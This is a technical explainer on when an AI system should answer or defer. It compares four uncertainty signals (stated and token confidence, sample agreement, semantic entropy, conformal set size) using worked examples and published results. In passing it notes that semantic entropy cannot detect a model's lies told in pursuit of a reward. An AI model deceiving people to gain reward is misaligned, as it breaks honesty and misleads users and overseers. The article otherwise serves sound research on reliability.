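# When uncertainty signals disagree: deciding whether an AI should answer or defer

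## Deferral and the four signals that inform it

In machine learning, deferral means handing a case to a person or another system instead of acting on the model's own answer. A program that reads medical scans can pass an ambiguous one to a radiologist, and a small language model can pass a hard question to a larger, more expensive one. Deferral is part of a wider practice called selective prediction, in which a system answers some cases and declines or defers the rest. In the basic setup described in Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), one function produces an answer, a second scores how far to trust it, and the system answers only if the score passes a threshold.

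The score is hard to produce because nobody can directly observe how likely a particular answer is to be right. Engineers instead rely on four common proxies: a single confidence number, the agreement among repeated samples, the semantic entropy of those samples, and the size of a conformal prediction set. These signals often agree, but when they don't, the system must still either answer or defer.

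### When answering is worth the risk

Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1, a right answer a loss of 0, and deferring a loss of c. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected loss from giving it is 1 − p. The system should therefore answer only when 1 − p ≤ c, or equivalently when p ≥ 1 − c. This is Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who studied the trade-off in early work on character recognition. If c is 0.2, for example, the threshold for p is 0.8.

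The rule asks for less than it seems to. As Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, point out, a system with a threshold of 0.8 has no use for knowing whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, because the decision comes out the same. All that matters is the side of the threshold on which the case falls. (At exact equality the two choices cost the same; Charoenphakdee and colleagues break the tie towards deferral.)

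*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes a grading scheme that leads to the same threshold. Tests of language models would state a confidence target t in the instructions, then award 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p exceeds t. Setting t = 1 − c gives Chow's rule, so a deferral cost of 0.2 corresponds to losing 4 points for each mistake.

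*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) turned this scoring into a training reward, rescaled to keep training stable, and wrote the target into each prompt. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the four-billion-parameter model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to about 81%, averaged over eight benchmarks. The model learned to respond to the target, but its accuracy fell about nine points short of the 90% target. Chow's rule is exact when applied to the true probability of being right, but a real system has only an estimate of that probability.

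This weakness has long been known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the relevant probabilities, which are usually unknown in real problems, and cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performed poorly when the estimates were inaccurate enough. The rule also treats c as a fixed penalty, although the actual penalty for deferring depends on how well the recipient can handle the case.

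### Measuring how well a system chooses

Two numbers describe a selective predictor at a given threshold. The answer rate is the share of cases the system answers itself. This is called coverage in the literature, but the word means something else in conformal prediction. Selective risk is the share of the system's answers that are wrong. A stricter threshold lowers the answer rate and, if the score is informative, the selective risk as well. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against the answer rate for every possible threshold, showing the trade-off between them.

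Suppose a model is right on 80% of all cases. If its score carries no information, selective risk stays at about 20% however many cases it defers, because it defers right and wrong answers in the same proportion. If its score ranks every right answer above every wrong one, selective risk is zero at any answer rate up to 80% and then climbs, reaching one wrong answer in nine at an answer rate of 90%. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far real classifiers fall short of this ideal curve.

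In practice, someone has to choose a point on the curve. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, use the usual method: they hold back a calibration set of cases with known right answers, then pick the most permissive threshold that keeps the error rate among answered cases at or below the target. The score doesn't have to be a probability, as long as it tends to be higher for riskier answers.

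Calibration and ranking are separate properties of a confidence score, and a score can do well on one but poorly on the other. A score is calibrated if answers with confidence p are right a share p of the time, so about 80% of answers scored 0.8 are right. The common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, which groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

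A model's confidence can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, and it can separate them without being well calibrated. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so any threshold will either accept all its answers or defer on all of them. A model that reports 99% whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong has an AUROC of 1 but is badly calibrated. Chow's threshold of 0.8 would accept all of this model's errors, while a threshold of 0.985, found on labelled cases, would defer on all of them.

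Of the two faults, poor calibration is much easier to repair. With labelled data, one can fit a function that maps raw scores to observed accuracy. But if the function always rises with the score, it doesn't change the order of the cases, and Rabanser and Papernot show that the system can then reach only the same combinations of answer rate and selective risk as before. They tested this on image classifiers of three sizes. Temperature scaling, the most popular repair, divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. It consistently reduced the calibration error but left the distance from the ideal curve largely unchanged. It can reorder a few cases when there are several classes, so it can have a small effect on ranking. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder cases, reduced that distance more than any other method they tried.

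Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared 80 models on a hard multiple-choice benchmark and found that language models, too, could be well calibrated without necessarily being good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Good calibration alone is therefore weak evidence that a signal is suitable for deciding when to defer.

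### What the four signals are

Point confidence is one number for how likely a particular answer is to be right. The simplest way to get it is to ask the model for a figure from 0 to 100 along with its answer, which is called stated confidence. This takes a single run and no access to the model's internals. Kumaran (2026) reports in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that it is the only confidence measure available for many widely deployed models. But it can be nearly useless as a score. When Kumaran asked one model, Gemma 4 31B, for its confidence on a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, more than 98% of the replies were 100.

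The alternative is token confidence, which one computes from the probabilities the model assigned to the words or word fragments (tokens) it produced. For an answer of n tokens, Tao and colleagues use

token confidence = exp[(1/n) · Σ ln p(token i)]

which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a token confidence of about 0.88, though the probability of the whole sequence is only about 0.68. The averaging stops long answers from looking doubtful merely because they are long. Token confidence also takes one run, but it needs access to the probabilities, which some providers withhold. Stated and token confidence both go by the name "confidence", and Kumaran's main conclusion is that they are not interchangeable.

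Sample agreement, also called self-consistency, dispenses with both the question and the probabilities. The system puts the same prompt to the model K times, with some randomness in the generation, and takes the share of samples that give the most common answer:

agreement = (number of samples giving the most common answer) / K

Measuring agreement takes K runs instead of one, which requires a lot of computation for reasoning models because they write out long working before they answer. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample, so ten samples could use up to 600,000 tokens on one question. The measure is also coarse, since ten samples can only produce agreement in steps of a tenth.

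Counting identical answers works for multiple choice and for numbers. It fails for sentences, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) set out in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deals with this by grouping the samples by meaning first. A second language model checks each pair of answers, and two answers go in the same group if each implies the other. The method then computes the entropy of the distribution over groups:

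semantic entropy = −Σ P(group k) · ln P(group k)

The result is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It is 0 when every sample means the same thing and ln K, about 2.3 for ten samples, when every sample means something different. In the full version, P(group k) comes from the token probabilities. A discrete version uses the share of samples in each group, so it doesn't need access to those probabilities, and it performed about as well in tests by Farquhar and colleagues. They used ten samples, plus a separate low-randomness run for the answer they graded, and comparing the samples' meanings took further computation. The grouping involves some judgement. In one of their examples, the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups and so flagged a correct answer about a launch date as doubtful.

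Agreement and semantic entropy overlap a good deal, but entropy also depends on how the minority samples are divided among other answers. A 6–4 split and a 6–1–1–1–1 split both have agreement of 0.6, while their entropies are about 0.67 and 1.23.

A conformal set is a set of candidate answers built to contain the right one at a chosen average rate, say 90% of the time. The engineer first chooses a score for how badly a candidate answer fits a case, such as 1 minus the share of samples that gave it. The engineer then computes this score for the right answer in each of n labelled calibration cases and sorts the results from smallest to largest. For a target miss rate α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. On a new case, the set holds every candidate whose score is at or below the cut-off.

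The size of the set is then the signal. One candidate suggests a clear case, and several suggest an ambiguous one. Rabanser describes a rule of deferring when the set is empty or larger than some limit. Building the set takes about as much computation as the underlying score, so a set built from ten samples takes ten runs. This signal requires labelled calibration data, which only help choose thresholds for the other three.

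Multi-sample methods such as semantic entropy measure uncertainty about the question, whereas point confidence applies to the specific answer the model gave. Tao and colleagues left multi-sample methods out of their comparison partly for this reason. The two kinds of signal can therefore differ without either being faulty.

### Two cases and two kinds of conflict

Two invented cases serve as running examples. In Case A, the model's stated confidence in its answer is 95%, but ten samples split 6–3–1 among three answers. Agreement is 0.6 and semantic entropy is about 0.90 nats. Under the score above, the three answers get 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, so a cut-off of 0.75 puts the first two in the conformal set. In Case B, all ten samples agree, so entropy is 0 and the same cut-off gives a set of one answer, but the model's stated confidence is only 55%.

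Suppose deferring costs 0.2, so that the threshold for stated confidence is 0.8, and suppose the engineers have set the other thresholds as follows.

| Signal | Answer when | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | at least 0.8 | 0.95: answer | 0.55: defer |
| Sample agreement | at least 0.8 | 0.6: defer | 1.0: answer |
| Semantic entropy | at most 0.5 nats | 0.90: defer | 0: answer |
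| Conformal set | one answer in the set | two: defer | one: answer |

Both cases are realistic. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals for Llama 3.1 70B on factual questions with a single right answer. Stated confidence averaged 94.8% and sample agreement 51.3%, while the model was right 48.0% of the time. On those figures, the samples would be the better guide in Case A. But on questions with six acceptable answers, accuracy rose to 61.7% while agreement fell to 35.9%, because the model spread its samples over several right answers. A 6–3–1 split may mean that the model is guessing, or that the question has more than one good answer.

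Published research also describes situations like Case B. Phillips and colleagues found that a small Qwen model's answers to many trivia questions had semantic entropy at or near zero, though some were right and others wrong. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations to predict correctness gave these questions widely varying scores. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites earlier work on consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample. So the 55% in Case B might be too low for an answer that is right, or it might be the only available warning that the answer is wrong.

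In this construction, agreement, entropy and the conformal set all come from the same ten samples, so they were likely to give similar results. The table therefore doesn't show three independent signals against one.

"Conflict" can mean two things here. In the table, it means that comparing each signal with its own threshold leads to different actions on the same case, which we call a contested case. This kind of conflict depends on where the thresholds are set. If the agreement threshold is lowered to 0.55, for example, the agreement signal no longer counts against answering Case A. Even two signals that rank every case identically can conflict if both have a threshold of 0.8 and one gives consistently higher scores. Recalibration removes the conflict in that situation.

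Signals disagree in the other sense when they rank two cases in opposite orders. Stated confidence ranks Case A as more certain than Case B, and the other three signals rank B as more certain than A. Moving a threshold or recalibrating in a way that preserves order doesn't change this. The disagreement matters most when the capacity to defer is limited. If a reviewer has time for only one of the two cases, ranking by stated confidence sends Case B and ranking by sample agreement sends Case A. Even two summaries of the same kind of data can conflict in this way. A 5–5 split has lower agreement than a 6–1–1–1–1 split, which suggests more uncertainty, but it also has lower entropy (0.69 against 1.23 nats), which suggests less.

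Chow's rule cannot resolve a disagreement between the four signals, because it takes a single probability p as input and the signals are competing proxies for p. There are five main approaches. The simplest is to choose one signal, calibrate it carefully and ignore the rest. The second is to use labelled cases to combine the signals into one probability, to which Chow's rule can then apply. A third, more cautious approach is to treat disagreement itself as a warning and defer when the signals diverge. The fourth puts less emphasis on which signals are used, and uses held-back data to guarantee the error rate of the final rule. The fifth is to base the decision on who would take over, since deferring Case A helps only if the person or system that receives it is more likely than the AI to get it right.

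## What point confidence, sample agreement and semantic entropy guarantee

Token probabilities, stated confidence, sample agreement and semantic entropy depend only on the model's output, so none of them can guarantee anything about truth without labelled data (cases with known right answers). If someone replaced a test's answer key, the model's accuracy would change, but all four measures would stay the same.

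### Three forms of point confidence

Token confidence starts from the probability that the model produces one exact string of tokens. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoCoA* that a model can assign very different probabilities to answers that mean the same thing, and that the probability of a meaning is the sum over all its phrasings, which a single run can't supply. If a model produces "Paris" with probability 0.5 and "It's Paris" with probability 0.4, either string alone understates the 0.9 probability that the model answers Paris. That 0.9 is not the probability that Paris is correct.

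Averaging over the tokens keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long, but the results no longer behave like probabilities. Suppose a model has only two possible answers, each with probability 0.5, and one is a single token long while the other is two tokens long. Their token confidences are 0.5 and about 0.71, which add up to more than 1. Farquhar and colleagues had to renormalise for this reason, and they write that length normalisation has had some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

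Another way to handle length is to rescale the raw sequence scores to span 0 to 1. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) did this for a small Llama model without using labels. Average confidence was 65% on school maths problems, where accuracy was 69%, but 59% on yes-or-no questions, where accuracy was 79%. The rescaled score depends on the most and least likely answers in the batch, so a close match with accuracy is largely luck.

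The second form of point confidence, usually written P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true or false. In the version Farquhar and colleagues used for comparison, the model first sees a list of its sampled answers, then the most probable one, and then the question. The prompt also contains up to 20 examples with the correct verdicts. P(True) does concern the answer's truth rather than its wording, but it is still a token probability and isn't guaranteed to match how often such answers are right.

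Stated confidence is further removed, because the model generates the figure as text. When Hobelsberger and colleagues asked the same Llama model for its confidence on the school maths problems, its answers averaged 98.8%, while its accuracy was 65.1%. The AUROC was 0.55, barely better than guessing. On trivia questions, its stated confidence averaged 68% against an accuracy of 50%, with a more useful AUROC of 0.70.

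Wang and colleagues measured all three forms for Llama 3.1 70B, on questions with one right answer and on similar questions with six acceptable ones:

| | One right answer | Six acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 61.7% |
| Token confidence | 77.6% | 71.0% |
| P(True) | 79.2% | 75.4% |
| Stated confidence | 94.8% | 92.3% |

All three were far too high, and they fell while accuracy rose. P(True) changed less than token confidence, probably because it involves judging an existing answer, so the number of other answers the model might have given matters less.

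In a variant of stated confidence, the model gives no number, and a second model reads the answer and scores hedging words such as "probably" and "might". In the comparison of 80 models by Tao and colleagues, this method beat both token confidence and stated numbers on calibration and on ranking. It did well partly because small models often failed to follow the instructions, and the second model scored those replies as uncertain. Many of them were wrong.

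### What rescaling on labelled data adds

The simplest form of rescaling sorts labelled answers into bins by raw score and replaces each score with the share of right answers in its bin. If answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more were right 65% of the time, a new answer with a stated confidence of 95% gets 0.65. This rescaled score estimates how likely the answer is to be right, and it can settle some conflicts between signals. In Case A, where the stated confidence was 95% and the samples split 6–3–1, a rescaled confidence of 0.65 would fall below the threshold of 0.8, and all four signals would then indicate deferral.

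The precision of the new score depends on the number of labels. If 80 of the 100 answers in a bin were right, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends about 8 percentage points on either side of 80%.

The guarantee is also an average. Written as a formula, calibration requires that, for every score s,

P(answer is right | score = s) = s

where the probability runs over some distribution of questions. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, stress that the definition depends crucially on that distribution. The formula conditions on the score and on nothing else, so it allows errors on particular kinds of question as long as they cancel out.

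If a system answers equal numbers of questions about historical dates and drug doses, gets 90% of the dates and 70% of the doses right, and gives every answer a score of 0.8, its scores are perfectly calibrated. With a deferral penalty of 0.2, it answers everything, although it should defer every question about doses. If doses later make up 80% of the questions, accuracy drops to 74%, while the model stays the same and every score stays at 0.8.

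One remedy is to rescale the score separately for each kind of question. This requires deciding in advance which kinds matter and having enough labels for each. The kinds can't be narrowed indefinitely, because if every question were its own kind, calibrating the score would require knowing each answer.

This problem also occurs in practice. Wang and colleagues note that confidence methods trained on labels can calibrate well within a domain but often generalise poorly to others. Similarly, a classifier that Farquhar and colleagues trained to predict errors from the model's internal state performed worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets. In Wang and colleagues' results, questions with six acceptable answers also score lower on average than questions with one. Using one rescaling for all questions may not be enough, because a rescaling that preserves the order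 of the scores can't correct this difference.

### Agreement measures how often the model repeats an answer

Let q be the share of times the model would give a particular answer if one went on sampling forever. The share of K samples with that answer is an estimate of q. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent draws, limits the error:

P(|share − q| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2Kε²)

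Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2K), which is about 0.43 for ten samples. An agreement of 0.6, as in Case A, is compatible with any true rate from 0.17 to 1. Hoeffding's bound is conservative, but even an exact binomial calculation gives a range from 0.26 to 0.88. Under Hoeffding's bound, getting within 0.1 of the true rate takes 185 samples.

Unanimous agreement among samples is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks. If a model gives an answer at a true rate of 0.9, that answer will appear in all ten samples 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Ten identical samples, as in Case B, rule out only true rates below about 0.74 at 95% confidence.

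These ranges also assume that you picked the answer before looking at the samples. Agreement is normally the share of samples that give the most common answer, and picking the answer this way biases the share upward. For example, if a model gives each of two answers with probability 0.5, the more common answer's share of ten samples is 0.62 on average.

The procedure in *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an answer chosen in advance is the model's single most frequent answer. It keeps the chance of a false certificate below a chosen level ε, even if the user watches the samples arrive and chooses when to stop. To certify the answer, the procedure needs strong evidence that it is more frequent than the runner-up so far, and a lower bound on its rate that exceeds an upper bound on the rate of any answer not yet seen. The second condition matters with few samples because,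 at ε = 0.05, the formula allows an answer that hasn't appeared in ten samples to have a true rate of almost 0.4. The expected number of samples grows roughly with the inverse square of the lead, so halving the lead about quadruples the number needed. The certificate covers only which answer the model gives most often, a guarantee that Ota and colleagues call "distinct from answer correctness".

Drawing more samples makes it easier to identify the model's most frequent answer, whether or not that answer is right. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) shows that, as samples are added, the error of a vote shrinks exponentially to zero if the most frequent answer is right, but its accuracy shrinks to zero if that answer is wrong. On a standard set of 500 competition maths problems, wrong answers outvoted right ones on more than a quarter of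 the problems for both models tested.

*Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models with Self-Consistency-Based Hallucination Detection* (2025) uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the chance that a majority of samples is wrong, assuming each sample is wrong with probability below one half. Checking that assumption requires labeled answers, and the assumption has to hold for the particular question being answered. A model with an overall error rate of 30% might be wrong in 30% of its samples on every question, in which case voting helps a great deal, or it might be always right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the rest, in which case voting does nothing.

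The paper also underestimates how many samples are needed. It concludes that 12 are enough for a 1% chance of error when each sample is wrong 30% of the time, but Hoeffding's bound gives 58. With 12 samples, the chance of no correct majority is about 12%.

When base models, which have learned only to predict text, answer directly, their sample agreement nearly always matches their accuracy without any rescaling. Nakkiran and colleagues found this by taking 50 samples per question, grouping them by meaning and comparing the largest group's share with accuracy, in more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and response style. If a base model's top answers had a share of 70% but were right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from those answers would reduce its training loss, and training tends to find such simple improvements. This mechanism requires that the model can in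 effect predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved part of this account and supported the rest with experiments. The account doesn't cover most of the models people use, which are tuned to follow instructions and were often overconfident. Within one family based on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version tuned on example responses were fairly well calibrated, while a version tuned further on preferences between responses was not. Step-by-step reasoning also made calibration worse, since a model can't easily predict the result of a calculation it hasn't done yet. When base models reasoned through school maths problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples, so agreement was lower than accuracy.

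Tao and colleagues found, by contrast, that post-training improved calibration in the Qwen3 family. The two results don't contradict each other, because Tao and colleagues measured token probabilities, stated confidence figures and hedging words from single runs. But one can't infer the calibration of agreement from that of point confidence, or the reverse.

"Agreement" can also refer to different quantities. Hobelsberger and colleagues average the similarity over all pairs of samples. If a pair counts as 1 when its answers match and 0 otherwise, Case A has a pairwise agreement of 0.4 (18 of 45 pairs match) and a top share of 0.6. Neither figure necessarily applies to the answer the user receives. If the system delivers the answer that appeared in three of the ten samples, the relevant share is 0.3. Vashurin and colleagues found that comparing the delivered answer with each sample worked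 reliably better than averaging over all pairs.

### How semantic entropy works and what moves it

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) credits semantic entropy to a 2023 paper by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar. The standard reference is the 2024 paper by Farquhar and colleagues, which says the method is meant to detect only confabulations. These are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. For instance, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

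Farquhar and colleagues exclude some errors from the scope of semantic entropy: those a model repeats because its training data were wrong, lies it tells in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They write that the method "does not guarantee factuality". Its AUROC averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. This average was measured on errors of every kind, so they regard it as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations.

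The semantic entropy method samples answers, groups those that imply each other, and computes the entropy of the group shares. To save time, it compares each answer in turn with only one member of each existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. This is safe if two answers that match a third always match each other. The judge that compares the answers can make mistakes, so this may not hold, and the order of the answers can then affect the grouping.

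Semantic entropy measures how much the model's sampled answers vary in meaning. *SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) extends the method and notes that its own score is not an exact probability of being correct. The same is true of semantic entropy. Converting an entropy of 0.9 nats into a chance of error requires labelled cases, as does converting a stated confidence of 95%.

Entropy is also harder to estimate than a single share. The usual plug-in estimate puts the observed shares straight into the entropy formula, and the result tends to be too low when there are few samples. If a model gives 20 answers with different meanings equally often, the true entropy is ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, but the estimate from ten samples can't exceed ln 10, or about 2.3. Meanings that don't appear in the sample contribute nothing, and those that do appear get shares that are too large. Even with two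 equally likely answers, where ten samples almost always contain both, the estimate averages 0.64 nats instead of the true 0.69, because any chance imbalance lowers it.

When entropy estimated from a sample is too low, rare answers cause most of the error. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) gives an example with 1,000 draws from a distribution whose entropy is 4.37 nats. The outcomes that never appeared had a combined probability of less than 5%, but they caused most of the underestimate.

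McCabe and colleagues tested five language models on four sets of questions, comparing the plug-in estimate of semantic entropy from ten samples with a reference value from 100 samples. The ten-sample estimate was too low on average. For Mistral 7B on biomedical questions, the typical (root-mean-square) error was about 1.4 nats, which is large because an estimate from ten samples can't exceed 2.3 nats. Using token probabilities instead of counts didn't fix the problem.

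Corrections for unseen meanings come from ecology, where researchers counting species face the same problem. The Good–Turing method estimates the total probability of unseen answers as the share of samples whose answer appeared only once. In Case A that is one sample in ten, so the observed answers should account for about 90% of the probability. A standard entropy correction, Chao–Shen, then scales down the observed shares and gives extra weight to rare answers, which raises Case A's entropy from 0.90 to about 1.06 nats.

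This correction fails when every sample is different, because it then assigns all the probability to unseen answers. McCabe and colleagues address this by adding a measure of how similar the answers are, and their version cut the error in the Mistral example to about 0.85 nats. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) also combines the correction with a similarity measure and reports the largest gains with the fewest samples.

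But the correction is a rough estimate. According to *SENECA* (2026), the worst-case mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is at least about 0.6/n for n samples. For ten samples, this means a typical error of about 0.25 in the unseen probability. The correction also has no effect in Case B, because no answer appeared only once, so the entropy stays at 0. Yet if the true rate of the unanimous answer were 0.74, the lowest rate consistent with ten identical samples, the true entropy would be at least 0.57 nats, above the deferral threshold of 0.5.

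Choosing the threshold on labelled cases corrects for some of the bias, provided the number of samples stays the same. A threshold set with ten samples won't carry over to five or fifty. The bias can distort the ranking of cases because it is larger for questions with many possible answers. Very uncertain questions then look more like moderately uncertain ones than they should.

Grouping errors can push the estimate in either direction. If ten answers all mean the same thing but the judge puts four of them in a separate group, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.67 nats and consistent answers look uncertain. If the samples split evenly between G12C and G12D and the judge treats the two as equivalent, the entropy falls from 0.69 nats to 0 and the confabulation goes undetected. McCabe and colleagues, who took the groups as given, note that frequent over-splitting could outweigh the downward bias.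 In general, one can't tell whether a reported semantic entropy is too high or too low.

### When agreement and entropy rank cases differently

The 6–1–1–1–1 and 5–5 splits showed that agreement and entropy can rank two cases in opposite orders. This can happen even with no sampling error and perfect grouping. Suppose a model's true answer shares match those splits, with 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 on the first question and 0.5 and 0.5 on the second. The four minority answers, which agreement does not count, contribute −4 × 0.1·ln 0.1 ≈ 0.92 of the first question's 1.23 nats of entropy, which is more than the second question's total of 0.69.

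We assume for now that each answer's share is also the probability that it is right. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, prove that a selective predictor should then rank cases by the expected loss of its output. This loss depends on what the system delivers and how errors count. Their proof concerns the average loss among accepted cases, averaged over all possible answer rates. The first case the system accepts counts at every answer rate and the last at only one, so the cases with the lowest expected loss should come first.

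| Measure | Shares 0.6, 0.1 × 4 | Shares 0.5, 0.5 | It equals the expected loss when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − top share | 0.40 | 0.50 | the system gives the most common answer and every error costs 1 |
| 1 − sum of squared shares | 0.60 | 0.50 | the system gives one answer drawn at random and every error costs 1 |
| Entropy | 1.23 | 0.69 | the system reports all the shares, and the loss is −ln of the share given to the right answer |

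If a system answers by majority vote and all errors are equally bad, its decision to defer should depend on the top share. It will be wrong 40% of the time on the first question and 50% of the time on the second, so it should defer the second one first, regardless of their entropies. In an experiment with a random forest classifier, Hofman and colleagues confirmed that matching the uncertainty measure to the loss gave the best order, with the clearest advantage when all errors were equally bad.

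The second row of the table describes a chatbot that samples once and gives that answer. The first question is then riskier, because the single sample may be one of the minority answers. Entropy ranks the two questions correctly here, though the exact measure is the sum of squared shares.

Entropy could also matter to the person who takes over, because it approximates the number of yes-or-no checks needed to find the right answer among the candidates. An even split between two answers takes one check. The five-way split takes 1.8 on average if the reviewer uses the best strategy of testing the most common answer first and then halving the rest. If the main downside of deferring is the reviewer's time, the question with higher entropy is the worse one to defer.

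Semantic entropy might also help spot unfamiliar inputs. Hofman and colleagues trained groups of image classifiers on one dataset and tested whether their uncertainty could flag images from others. An entropy-based measure did best, with an AUROC of 0.87 in one typical comparison, against 0.78 for a measure based on the top answer. The entropy-based measure captures disagreement between several trained models, which semantic entropy from a single model doesn't isolate, so this is only indirect support.

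When some errors do more harm than others, the expected loss depends on what the answers are as well as how often each is sampled, so neither sample agreement nor semantic entropy is enough to decide whether to answer or defer. An even split between two harmless answers has the same agreement and entropy as an even split between a safe dose and a lethal one.

With ten samples, chance can also hide the difference in agreement. The even two-way split has an average measured top share of 0.62, above its true value of 0.5, because the top share always counts whichever answer came up most often. The five-way split averages about 0.60, so the measured order is slightly reversed on average. The entropies are far enough apart that their measured order is usually correct.

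The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that an answer's share of the samples equals its probability of being right. A scatter of minority answers might mean that the model is guessing, in which case its most common answer could be right much less than 60% of the time. In the tests by McCabe and colleagues, an estimate of how many different meanings the model could produce, ignoring their shares, flagged wrong answers better than the plug-in entropy did. Only labelled cases can show whether this kind of scatter predicts errors on a given task.

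## What the size of a conformal prediction set guarantees

Conformal prediction uses labelled cases from the start, so unlike the other three signals, it guarantees that the set will contain the right answer in at least a chosen share of cases. But a deferral rule uses the size of the set, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

### The procedure and its guarantee

The procedure described earlier is split conformal prediction, the usual version. It is named for splitting the labelled data into one part for training the model and another for calibrating the sets. The cut-off is found by sorting the scores of the right answers in the n calibration cases and taking the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. The engineer has to choose the scoring method without using the calibration data.

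For a target miss rate α, the guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the right answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) prove both limits in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. The lower limit holds for any model and any score, however poor, as long as the cases are exchangeable. Cases are exchangeable when every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely, as with independent draws from a single source.

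The proof is easiest to see with ranks. Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and one new case, with no tied scores. If the 100 cases are exchangeable, the score of the right answer to the new case is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. For α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 90th smallest calibration score, so the set includes the right answer exactly when its score is among the 90 smallest of all 100, which happens 90% of the time. With eight or fewer calibration cases at the same α, there are too few scores to set a cut-off, so the set has to include every possible answer.

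The upper limit on coverage also requires that scores don't tie. Scores based on ten samples often tie, because a share of ten samples has only eleven possible values. Suppose the right answer scores 0.6 or less in 85% of cases and 0.7 or less in 96%. A target of 90% then puts the cut-off at 0.7, and the actual coverage is about 96%, so the sets are larger than the target requires. Breaking ties at random fixes this, but then two identical cases can get different sets.

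Neither limit restricts how large a set can be. If the model fits poorly, its sets must be large to reach the target and might contain nearly every candidate. *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) points out that conformal methods had rigorous guarantees on their error rate but not on set size, and derives estimates and bounds for the average size.

### An average over cases

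The promised 90% is an average in two respects. First, it averages over the calibration sets that the engineer might have drawn. Any particular set gives a cut-off that is somewhat too high or too low, and the system uses that cut-off for all future cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of the resulting long-run coverage for independent cases without ties. With a 90% target, its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points for 99 calibration cases and about 1 point for 999. An unlucky engineer with 99 cases could therefore end up with 85% coverage.

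Second, the guarantee averages over the new cases. Split conformal prediction guarantees this average, called marginal coverage, but not conditional coverage, which would hold for each kind of case separately. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives the example of an imaginary skin clinic where 95% of the patients are white and 5% are Black. Coverage of 92% for white patients and 62% for Black patients would satisfy a 90% guarantee. In the paper's experiment on real images of seven skin conditions, overall coverage met the target, but coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for every other condition, including melanoma.

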